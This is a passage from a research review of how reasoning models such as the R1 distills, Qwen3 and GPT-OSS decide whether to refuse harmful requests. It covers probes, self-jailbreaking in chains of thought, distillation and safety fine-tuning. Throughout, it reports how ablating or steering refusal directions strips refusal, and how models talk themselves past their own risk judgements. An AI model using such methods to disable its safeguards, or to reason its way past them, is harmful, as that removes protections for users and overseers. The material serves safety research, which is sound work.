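A wider range of models also shows signs of remaining inclined to refuse during reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, such as the R1 distills, the predicted probability of refusal rose and levelled off close to that of well-aligned chat models, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The drop was smaller when they cut the reasoning short, and there was little or no drop in the Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which are safer. The high scores mid-reasoning suggest that the poorly aligned models still detect something wrong with the request. But Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests that models refused and harmless requests that they answered, so it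 can't separate recognising harm from intending to refuse. The timing also fits poorly with Yong and Bach's account, in which perceived harm falls whenever the model makes an excuse, often long before the end.

### How much self-jailbreaking explains

Self-jailbreaking accounted for only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers in the nine models Yong and Bach studied, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the rest. The remaining cases don't contradict the broader view, because a model that had become more compliant might answer without making an excuse. But the measurements of excuses don't explain these cases, which make up more than half of the harmful answers in some models.

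In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much higher shares. They divided each chain of thought into stages of identifying risk, analysing it and planning a response. Using 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, they counted a failure as self-jailbreaking if the model identified the risk but later overrode that judgement. Self-jailbreaking accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. They assessed only the text, using language models as judges, but their judge's classifications agreed well with those of two human experts.

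Much of the difference between Mao and colleagues' findings and those of Yong and Bach comes from how they define self-jailbreaking. Mao and colleagues' largest category is "warning", in which the model decides that a disclaimer is enough and then answers. The table shows each category's share of the self-jailbreaking cases, to the nearest percentage point.

| Model | Warns but answers | Reinterprets the request as benign | Makes a logical error |
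|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 37% | 4% |

For DeepSeek-R1, benign reinterpretation made up about 41% of the 93.7%, or about 38% of all unsafe answers, which is well within Yong and Bach's range. The models and prompts differ, so this isn't a strict comparison, but most of the apparent disagreement disappears when warnings are excluded.

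A model that warns the user and then helps hasn't argued that the request is harmless, at least not in its text. If warnings are as common as Mao and colleagues report, greater readiness to help may be enough to explain many cases of compliance, without a drop in perceived harm. However, many WildJailbreak prompts come with a false story or another disguise, so a model that reinterprets such a prompt as benign may be accepting the user's excuse instead of inventing its own.

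Mao and colleagues also tried to repair the reasoning without changing the part where the model notices risk. They had each model rewrite its later analysis and plan, then fine-tuned it on the corrected chains of thought. The ASR of Qwen3-32B on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, and its score on AIME 2024 stayed at about 82%. The model's existing recognition of risk was evidently good enough for this repair to work. But the training used 15,000 harmful queries, and other forms of safety training also lowered the rate, so the result doesn't show that faulty analysis was the only problem.

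In a variation on this experiment, the training examples kept the original faulty reasoning but followed it with a self-check and a safe answer. When Qwen3-8B learned to write only the self-check and the answer, its ASR on WildJailbreak was 8.0%. When it also learned to write the faulty reasoning, the rate was 22.4%, even though every example still ended safely. Learning to write these excuses appears to weaken refusal, which supports the idea that they influence the model's decision rather than just justify one it has already made.

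Mao and colleagues don't compare any reasoning model with its parent, so their experiments can't show that reasoning training increased compliance. That claim rests mainly on projections from s1.1-7B, which Yong and Bach measured along directions taken from its Qwen parent. Steering along these directions does affect s1.1-7B, so they remain relevant to its behaviour. But if training partly rotated the model's representation of harm, a lower score on the parent's harm direction might not mean that the model perceived less harm. Extracting both directions again from s1.1-7B would help to check this, but that is difficult because the model responds more weakly to system prompts. Yong and Bach also fine-tuned a chat-trained Llama-3-8B model on the s1 data. Taking the same measurements on the resulting model would show whether the pattern extends beyond Qwen.

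## The case that the refusal decision moves into the chain of thought

Many measurements so far come from the end of the prompt. In a chat model that is a natural place to look for the refusal decision, because the next few words will begin either an answer or a refusal. A reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers and could decide whether to refuse at any of them. If it does, a refusal direction computed at the end of the prompt misses part of the mechanism, and a weak signal there doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to refuse.

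One argument for this view doesn't depend on experiments. Given the same prompt, a transformer computes the same activations at the end of it every time, apart from rounding errors. The only randomness comes from sampling tokens. So if a model refuses a request in some runs and answers it in others, its activations at the end of the prompt can determine only the probability of refusal, not what happens in a particular run. The same is true of chat models, but they refuse plain harmful requests so consistently that this probability almost settles the outcome.

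The word "moves" is slightly too strong. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model used in most of these experiments, was trained from a base model without chat training, so it may never have had a refusal decision at the end of the prompt. The experiments also don't compare any reasoning model with the model it was trained from, so they can show where refusal forms in a finished reasoning model but not where it formed before.

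### The "caution" direction

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) made the claim only for R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, an early version of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They ran the model on harmful requests and kept 81 runs with a clear outcome (a StrongREJECT score above 0.85 or below 0.10). For each run, they took two averages of the residual stream, one over the last three tokens before the reasoning and one over the first 150 tokens of the reasoning. A classifier predicted the outcome better from the reasoning tokens than from the tokens before them. At layer 17, the refused and answered runs formed separate groups in the reasoning but overlapped at the end of the prompt.

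The difference in means over the reasoning tokens gave a direction that was called "caution" because activations aligned with it most where the text discussed law and ethics. On 116 requests that the model had refused, ablating this direction raised the mean score from 0.01 to 0.71, while ablating a direction from the end-of-prompt tokens raised it only to 0.06. Selection explains a small part of the larger rise. The requests were chosen because one answer to each had scored below 0.03, and five new answers without intervention averaged 0.14.

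Their most telling experiment restricted the intervention to the reasoning tokens. Using a direction computed from slightly more data, ablation gave a mean score of 0.78 at every token and 0.69 on the reasoning tokens alone. On requests that the model had answered, adding the direction at every token lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.24, and adding it only on the reasoning tokens lowered it to 0.34. The restricted runs left the prompt's activations unchanged, so those activations alone did not determine the result.

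The classifier result is weaker evidence. By the 150th token, the model may have written that the request is illegal, and the classifier may just be detecting those words. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that can abstain from acting, warns that activations recorded after reasoning may contain information copied from the generated explanation. It also included a control that the "caution" experiment lacked, a predictor given only the text. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, probes on the activations did barely better than this predictor, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.631 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the end of the reasoning, the probes reached 0.976. This is good evidence that the decision whether to abstain comes late, but it is not evidence about refusing harmful requests.

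### How much the chain of thought settles

In the 2026 version, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four models and added an experiment that doesn't depend on any direction. As described earlier, they sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Call the 25 scores for prompt i the set s_i, and the five scores that follow its chain j the set s_ij. If the chain settles the outcome, answers that share a chain should agree with one another even where the 25 answers as a whole do not. So they compared two average standard deviations:

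E[σ(s_i)], the spread given only the prompt

E[σ(s_ij)], the spread given the prompt and the chain

A standard identity links the two kinds of spread for any one prompt, if every chain has the same number of answers:

Var(s_i) = mean over j of Var(s_ij) + variance over j of the chains' mean scores

The last term is the part of the variation that is between chains. The table shows the calculation for four invented prompts, with a harmful answer scored as 1 and a refusal as 0.

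| Harmful answers from each chain, out of 5 | Spread given the prompt | Average spread given the chain | Share of variance between chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 100% |
| 4, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 47% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 17% |

The model refuses 15 times out of 25 in each of the first three rows, but the chain of thought fully determines whether it refuses in the first row and has no effect in the third. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses to the identity-theft request mentioned earlier followed the first row's pattern.

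Across the full set of 2,446 prompts, fixing the chain reduced the spread in every model.

| Model | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the prompt and the chain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The last row of the invented table is a reason for caution about the first three models. One stray answer out of 25 is almost no evidence about the chains, yet the average spread falls from 0.20 to 0.08, because the other four chains each contribute a spread of zero and averaging standard deviations isn't the same as averaging variances. Stray answers like this could account for some of the halving in the two distills. The variances for each prompt would be a safer measure, since chance alone would put only about a sixth of the variance between chains.

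A single stray answer would lower GPT-OSS-20B's spread by about 60%, but the spread fell by more than 90%, so this explanation can't account for the whole drop. The outcome is therefore almost always settled once GPT-OSS-20B has finished its reasoning. But the spread was small to begin with, because on most prompts the model gives the same kind of answer whatever chain of thought it writes. For those prompts, the test can't show whether the decision comes at the end of the prompt or later.

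### Resampling one sentence at a time

The variance test fixes a whole chain of thought, including any closing sentence in which the model says it will decline. An answer that matches such a sentence doesn't show much about when the model became committed to refusing. To investigate this, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method that *Thought Anchors* (2025) used to identify the most important steps in a chain of reasoning. They cut a chain after its first sentence, let the model write the rest of the reasoning and an answer ten times, and averaged the scores. They repeated this after each later sentence. If the average jumps to 0 or 1 after one sentence and stays there, the opening settled the outcome. If it drifts towards 0 over many sentences, the model moved towards refusal gradually.

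They applied this to 32 prompts whose outcomes varied a lot. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome on some prompts changed abruptly at the first sentence, and openings with nearly the same meaning led to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome changed more gradually over the reasoning.

For the distill, this only partly supports the theory, because the decision comes just after the prompt and before most of the deliberation. The result also seems to conflict with the late drop in refusal scores that Yin and colleagues found in the R1 distills. Both findings could hold if Yin and colleagues' probe mostly detects that a request is harmful, since its score could then stay high long after the opening sentence had made a harmful answer likely.

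The contrast between the two models is not clear-cut, because each was tested on its own set of prompts, drawn from the requests on which it wavered. The published examples for R1-Distill-Llama-8B concern identity theft, fabricated news and a false story about a politician. Those for GPT-OSS-20B are borderline, such as a question about what might trigger self-harm and a request for a post against surrogacy, and a model might well take longer to decide on borderline requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues also point out that the models differ in size as well as training. GPT-OSS-20B refused far more than the other three models, so deciding during the reasoning is compatible with frequent refusal, and a later decision can't by itself explain why the R1 distills comply.

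### Ablation in four models

For the 2026 ablation tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model. They computed the first from the end-of-prompt tokens, by contrasting prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. They computed the second from all the reasoning tokens, by contrasting chains that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance. They ablated each direction at every layer and token, then measured the mean StrongREJECT score on 24 requests that all four models had refused, and the share of 487 held-out requests that the model still refused. They counted a request as refused if its mean score was under 0.4.

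| Model | Score, reasoning direction | Score, end-of-prompt direction | Refused before ablation | Refused, reasoning direction | Refused, end-of-prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

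If reasoning models decide whether to refuse during the reasoning, the reasoning direction should work better than the end-of-prompt direction. It clearly did in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only model in the 2025 version. In the other three, the end-of-prompt direction scored higher on the 24 requests, while the reasoning direction left slightly fewer refusals among the 487. Scores varied widely on the 24 requests, which is a small sample, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

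Unfinished runs also distort the GPT-OSS-20B scores. After ablation of the end-of-prompt direction, 39.9% of the model's runs on the 24 requests never finished their reasoning. Some looped endlessly and others turned into gibberish, and each unfinished run counted as 0. Dividing 0.562 by the share of runs that finished gives a mean of about 0.94, compared with about 0.54 for the reasoning direction. So in the model whose refusals formed most gradually, the end-of-prompt direction was more effective, at least among runs that finished.

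Yamaguchi and colleagues took the direction from the end of the prompt but ablated it throughout the reasoning as well, so their result doesn't show that the model makes the decision at the end of the prompt. To locate the decision, they would need to ablate the direction on the prompt alone and then on the reasoning alone. The 2025 experiment restricted ablation to the reasoning, but it used only one model and the "caution" direction, which came from the reasoning tokens.

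Yamaguchi and colleagues weakened their claim between the two versions. In 2025, they concluded that R1-Distill-Llama-8B makes its safety decisions during its reasoning rather than at the boundary between prompt and response. By 2026, they called both vectors refusal directions and concluded that the chain of thought influences refusal, and that a single direction captures refusal less cleanly than it does in chat models. The change fits their results, because the reasoning direction had a large advantage only in the original model.

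Ablation works less cleanly in reasoning models partly because it harms benign reasoning. On three tests (competition maths, graduate-level science and a set of hard general problems), the ablated models did worse in all but two cases, typically losing 5% to 30% of their original score. Arditi and colleagues had found an average loss of less than one point in chat models. But they used general knowledge and maths tests on models that don't write long chains of thought, and a small disturbance at every token may do more harm over thousands of tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured the loss only with the reasoning direction, which averages over whole chains and so may include differences in style between working on a problem and discussing whether to help with it. Deleting such a difference could easily damage reasoning about maths. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction might do less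 damage, or it might do more, judging by the unfinished runs in GPT-OSS-20B.

The comparison with chat models is uncontrolled because Yamaguchi and colleagues did not run a chat model through their own procedure. They compared their results with those of Arditi and colleagues, who used different requests and a different measure of harm. Ablation also had mixed success in chat models. For example, it left most refusals in place in Llama-2 7B under the default system prompt. Ablating a single direction can also work well in a reasoning model. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), it raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-14B from 11% to 91%.

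### Steering with the chain held fixed

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated steering's effect on the answer from its effect on the reasoning. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench that R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused. They computed refusal directions from refused harmful requests and harmless ones, either at the end of the prompt or at the marker that closes the reasoning, and steered the model away from refusal. The table shows the share of requests that the model then answered.

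| Direction used | Chain of thought | Answered | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | original | 0% | the starting point |
| end of prompt | original, text fixed | 39% | the push on the answer, against reasoning that had led to refusal |
| end of reasoning | original, text fixed | 43% | the same, with a direction from just before the answer |
| end of prompt | removed | 70% | the push on the answer with no reasoning to oppose it |
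| end of prompt | rewritten under steering | 94% | the push on the answer and on the reasoning together |
| none | rewritten under steering, then swapped in | 48% | the altered text alone |

Four of these conditions form a two-by-two experiment. Steering alone flips 39% of the refusals, altering the chain of thought alone flips 48%, and doing both flips 94%. If the two effects were independent, doing both would flip about 68%. The higher figure suggests that the effects add up towards the same threshold, so many refusals that neither intervention flips alone flip when both are applied. Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and the chain of thought jointly maintain refusal.

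They also infer that the original chain counteracts the steering, because removing the reasoning raised the figure from 39% to 70%. That is plausible, but the experiment lacks a condition with no reasoning and no steering. The model refused all 100 requests after reasoning about them, but it might have answered some of them without reasoning. Any such answers would count toward the 70% even though steering did not cause them.

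The 39% figure is also uncertain. Steering acted on every token, so the model processed the chain with altered activations even though the text stayed the same. In both examples that Yang and colleagues print for this condition, the unsteered model had also spent most of the chain working out how to do the harmful task before it refused. Steering may have mainly reversed refusals like these. An automatic classifier identified the refusals. It recognised 84% of those in a set of 50 hand-labelled responses, so it may have counted some reworded refusals as harmful answers. One printed "compliant" answer ends by recommending ethical alternatives.

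The 94% result fits poorly with the paper's title, which suggests that a single direction isn't enough in a reasoning model. In the usual test on chat models, the model writes everything after the prompt under steering. The comparable condition here lets the model rewrite its reasoning, and in that condition one direction worked about as well as Yang and colleagues would expect in a chat model. Holding the chain of thought fixed is more like making a chat model keep the first half of a refusal and steering only the second half. Steering might be less effective in a chat model under that constraint too, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

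### Moved, spread out or badly estimated

When ablating a direction removes less refusal than expected, the decision may have moved to later tokens, or refusal may depend on several directions at once. The experimenter may also simply have estimated the direction poorly.

Sampling noise and wrong labels can easily produce a poor estimate of the refusal direction. Suppose the true difference between the average activations for refused and answered inputs is a vector of length 1, and sampling noise adds a perpendicular error of the same length. The estimated direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the true one, and ablating it removes only half of the true component (0.71 squared). If 30% of the labels in each group are also wrong, the difference shrinks to 0.4 while the noise stays about the same, so the cosine drops to 0.37 and ablation removes only 14%. An experimenter could then conclude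 that refusal had moved or spread out when it was still a single direction.

Something similar may have happened in the 2025 experiment. Yamaguchi and colleagues labelled each run by its own outcome, but one run's outcome is a noisy label for activations that are identical in every run of the same prompt. The 2026 version kept only prompts for which at least 80% of the 25 answers agreed, and the mean score after ablating the end-of-prompt direction in R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 0.06 to 0.294. The layer and the test requests also changed, so better labels may not explain the whole increase, but how the direction is estimated clearly matters. Even adding 25 harmful and 25 harmless examples to the original data improved the "caution" direction's score from 0.71 to 0.78.

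Yamaguchi and colleagues cite the generally low cosines between their two directions as evidence that refusal is spread over several directions. But they computed these vectors at different tokens and from different contrasts, and a mechanism with successive steps could produce the same result. If a signal at the end of the prompt leads to cautious reasoning, and cautious reasoning leads to refusal, the two steps could use different directions, and blocking either step would stop the refusal. Ablating both directions together would help distinguish these explanations, because if the directions act in parallel, removing both should have a clearly larger effect than removing either one.

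A forum post from October 2025, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, tested several refusal directions in the Qwen3 family. Its author sorted about 1,200 harmful requests into 74 topics and computed difference-in-means vectors for separate topics, which gave 12 directions with cosine similarities of around 0.3. Removing refusal from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B required ablating several directions, not just one. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same except in the 14B model, though the test had only 100 questions.

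The post is weaker evidence than the papers. It has no chat model as a control, and its author mentions that ablating a single direction can also fail completely in Llama 3.2 3B, which is not a reasoning model. The post's negative results conflict with the success of a single direction in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* and with the drop in Qwen3-8B's refusals from 60.0% to under 9% in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests. The post's author left the first three layers and the embedding matrix unedited, which may explain part of the conflict. Classifiers trained from different random starting points also found different refusal directions, which the author, replying to a reader, attributed to a small, narrow dataset. This variation is at least as much evidence of poor estimation as it is evidence that the model has many refusal directions.

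Chat models also have more than one refusal direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues and Joad and colleagues found. Another forum study, *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, ablated a separate direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Leaving out layer 12, the source of the best single direction, did not change the result. So if refusal in a reasoning model depends on several directions, reasoning training may not be the cause.

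The best evidence that reasoning models handle refusal in a way other models don't comes from GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies three directions in that model: a "harmful" vector that tracks harm before the reasoning starts, a "mismatch" vector that tracks whether the chain of thought fits the prompt, and an ordinary refusal vector. The refusal vector separated refused from answered requests best, but steering along it tended to cause endless deliberation, much like the loops that followed ablation in GPT-OSS-20B. Steering along the mismatch vector changed how far the model relied on its own reasoning. Steering one way made it comply abruptly, and steering the other way made it question itself repeatedly. On this account the decision depends on an early judgement of harm, on the reasoning,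 and on a further signal that controls which of them prevails, so it has not moved from the prompt to the chain. The study covers one model that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, so the R1 distills may have nothing comparable.

### Whether the text causes the refusal

Fixing the text of the chain of thought gives good causal evidence that its words affect refusal. Two runs on the same prompt start from identical activations, and all later activations follow from the prompt and the tokens the model samples. If one chain reliably leads to refusal and another to compliance, the difference must therefore come through the sampled tokens. An intervention by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they swapped the chains but kept the prompt unchanged and the steering off, 48% of the refusals disappeared.

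This leaves open which words matter, and whether they matter as reasons. If a chain weighs the law, considers the victims and concludes that the model must decline, the spread will be just as low even if an incidental phrase in the first sentence settled the decision. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original chains stressed ethics and the steered ones left it out, but they did not check this across all samples or test whether deleting the ethical passages would increase compliance. Deleting them by hand would be a doubtful test anyway, because *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to a chain had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, where the model itself writes the alternative. A model may also repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, so a fair test has to resample until the idea no longer reappears. None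 of these studies has done that for the ethical passages in a refusal.

In some settings, the decision comes before the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that choose whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering along the decision direction flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the chain of thought then often justified the new choice instead of resisting it. Refusal could work the same way on requests where the outcome is already nearly certain at the end of the prompt. Where the same prompt can lead to either refusal or compliance, the decision can't precede all of the reasoning, but it could come in the first few sampled words, with the rest of the chain rationalising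 it. The resampling showed roughly this pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

GPT-OSS-20B again looks different in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which tried to predict models' final answers to ordinary questions from activations before the reasoning. The probes were considerably less accurate in GPT-OSS-20B than in chat models on every dataset but one, a set of questions about anachronisms, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9. Even there, steering had a negligible effect on the answers. The paper's explanation is that reasoning models compute the answer largely within the chain of thought. The corresponding experiment for refusal in the same model would steer or ablate activations only at the prompt tokens.

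## The case that distillation never passes refusal on

Most of DeepSeek's distilled models started from base models without chat training, so there may have been little refusal for distillation to weaken. These models may answer harmful requests because nothing in their training taught them to refuse reliably. The earlier explanations apply only if a reasoning model once had a working refusal mechanism that training then weakened, outweighed or moved.

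A teacher model can learn to refuse through rewards on prompts that might draw a harmful answer. A student trained only on the teacher's maths solutions can become good at maths without learning any of the teacher's refusal behaviour.

### DeepSeek's teacher and students

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the teacher's training. The company first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of conversational chains of thought. It then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting checkpoint to generate solutions for another round of supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples.

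A second reinforcement-learning stage then ran for 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general requests and rewards for helpfulness and safety. The safety reward came from a separate model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts, each with a response labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored the chain of thought as well as the answer. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training on such rewards can teach a model to earn high scores without giving better answers.

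The students had only supervised training, on the same 800,000 samples used to train R1. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning V3-Base on those samples instead of continuing from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The finished R1 therefore had the same supervised training as its students, on a much larger base model, plus the second reinforcement-learning stage.

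Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the samples as generated by DeepSeek-R1, which is only loosely true. About 600,000 came from the checkpoint after the first reinforcement-learning stage, before any safety reward was used. The other 200,000 or so came partly from the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model. By DeepSeek's description, the students never imitated the version of R1 that had the safety training.

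| Type of sample | Number | Average length in tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

Any refusals were probably among the general samples, because DeepSeek kept only correct solutions to the reasoning problems. The general samples cover tasks such as creative writing, factual questions, translation and role-play. DeepSeek doesn't say in its description of the data whether they also include harmful requests or refusals. They may, since V3 refuses some requests and DeepSeek reused part of V3's data. General samples make up 22% of the total but only 6% of the tokens, so refusals were at most a small part of the training data. They might still have had some effect, as Yong and Bach restored refusal in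 s1.1-7B with only 50 safety examples.

The R1 distills did learn to refuse sometimes, but not robustly. R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused more than a third of the held-out requests in Yamaguchi and colleagues' ablation tests. Some of this behaviour could come from pretraining. DeepSeek noticed that web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the Llama and Qwen base models may have picked up refusals from similar pages.

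It is also unclear whether the last training stage would have helped the distilled models much. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 safety questions in Chinese and English, without the external filter it uses in its own service. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and refused 5.6%, while V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% and refused 8.1%. When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions, the unsafe share rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. So R1, the teacher, didn't refuse robustly even after its safety training. DeepSeek also preferred a safe answer with a warning to a refusal, which may have limited how much refusal its models learned. DeepSeek's safety report doesn't cover the distilled models.

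### Opening sentences shared by two students

Yamaguchi and colleagues found signs that students copy habits that affect refusal, even if they don't copy a reliable rule for when to refuse. They took five opening sentences that R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written in response to one request about identity theft. They started the model's chain of thought with each sentence in turn and sampled 15 continuations, then gave the same openings to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the mean StrongREJECT scores, where 0 is a refusal.

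| Opening sentence | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me…" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Calls the question concerning | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Describes the task as educating someone | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Nearly identical to the sentence below | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might…" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Although the first and last openings describe the same request in similar words, the Llama student always refused after the first and almost always helped after the last. The openings rank in the same order by the Qwen student's scores, except for a tie at the top. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students may have inherited this link between openings and outcomes from their teacher.

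The training data offer a possible explanation. An opening about someone asking presents the text as a request, which the model can decline, whereas one about figuring something out presents it as a problem to solve. DeepSeek's published maths example opens much like the second. If that style is typical, the students were trained on many such openings followed by a solution and few, if any, followed by a refusal. But the wording doesn't fully determine the response, since the sentence about educating someone also begins with "I'm trying to figure out" and usually led the Llama student to refuse.

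The evidence for transfer is limited. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested openings from the Llama student on the Qwen student but not the reverse, and they didn't test the teacher, as they acknowledge. They also chose the request from those where the Llama student's outcome varied most between chains of thought, so an opening may matter much less on other requests.

A shared teacher might not be necessary, since any language model given the start of a sentence about figuring out how to do something might continue it with a method. Testing the same openings on the students' base models and on a reasoning model with a different teacher would help settle this. A test of the teacher would be more informative if it used the checkpoint that wrote most of the samples rather than the finished R1.

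Yamaguchi and colleagues also suggest that a student may learn by imitation to write sentences that weigh up a request without fully using them to decide. Its training never rewarded it for deciding well. This would explain why the first sentence often settles the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whereas GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, decides more gradually.

The suggestion is more plausible for refusal than for reasoning in general, since the R1 distills can solve difficult maths problems. But the comparison with GPT-OSS-20B doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. OpenAI's method first fine-tunes a model on examples of reasoning about safety policies, then applies reinforcement learning with a judge that takes safety into account, so GPT-OSS-20B also learned partly by imitation. It may deliberate better about harmful requests because OpenAI gave it practice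 at doing so.

### When a teacher's safety data suit a student badly

Even if the students lacked safety examples, training them on safe responses from a stronger model doesn't always work well. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that safety gains from supervised fine-tuning don't carry over between model architectures, and that data distilled from DeepSeek's models transfer poorly.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, offer an explanation based on mismatch. A teacher may write safe responses in ways that the student rarely would, so learning to imitate them changes the student more than safety requires. Suppose that a student's output distribution for some prompt is p, that a safety filter accepts a share α of its responses, and that p⁺ is the student's distribution over the accepted ones. For any set of training responses r that all pass the filter,

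KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the minimum change needed to make the student always respond safely. The second is the extra change from using responses that differ from the student's own safe ones, and it is zero only when r matches p⁺.

Suppose a student responds safely 20% of the time, and 90% of its safe responses are brief refusals and 10% are long explanations. The unavoidable KL divergence is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the teacher's safe responses are 10% brief refusals and 90% long explanations, they add 1.76, for a total of 3.37. The student's own safe responses would add nothing to the 1.61.

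A student that rarely refuses produces few safe responses to learn from. Lee and colleagues therefore put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They keep the responses that a safety classifier accepts and fine-tune the student to give those responses without the instruction. For harmless prompts, the student generates its training responses as usual.

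The instruction can also change which safe responses the student writes. Lee and colleagues compare this distortion with the mismatch from a teacher:

K_teacher − K_self = (1 − λ)G_harmless + λG_harmful − λH

Each K is the average KL divergence between the training responses and the original student. λ is the share of harmful prompts, the two G terms measure the extra divergence of the teacher's responses on each type of prompt, and H is the extra divergence the instruction causes. Self-generated data therefore stay closer to the student unless the instruction changes the student's safe responses by more than the teacher's responses differ from them. If the instruction changed the proportions in the example from 90/10 to 70/30, H would be about 0.15, much less than the teacher's 1.76.

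Lee and colleagues also derive an upper limit on H. The limit depends on how unevenly the instruction raises the probability of different safe responses. If the instruction made every safe response four times as likely, H would be zero. In the 70/30 example, the limit is about 0.37.

This result is about closeness, and Lee and colleagues agree that closeness alone doesn't determine how well a student performs. They compared their self-generated data with two datasets from outside teachers, SafeChain (responses from R1) and STAR-1 (1,000 responses based on safety policies). The table shows the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT.

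| Model | Before | After SafeChain | After STAR-1 | After self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.1% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6% | 54.6% | 47.9% | 41.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 57.5% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Self-generated data worked best in three of these five models, and STAR-1 in the other two. STAR-1 made R1-Distill-Llama-8B much safer than self-generated data did. But it also reduced the model's average reasoning accuracy from 67.7% to 64.5%, while self-generated data left it almost unchanged. The methods also differ in amount of data and training settings, so the scores don't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

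A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating that effect. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each generate safety data for the other, using the same refusal instruction. Their safety score averages three harmful-answer rates and the rate of refusing harmless prompts, so lower is better. The R1 distill's score fell by 14.3 points after training on Qwen3's data and by 8.0 points after training on its own. Both models reasoned less well after training on the other's data, and Qwen3's accuracy fell by 22.6 points. A mismatch between the model and its training data therefore seems to explain damage to reasoning better than it explains a failure to learn refusal.

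### Hesitation in the teacher's refusals

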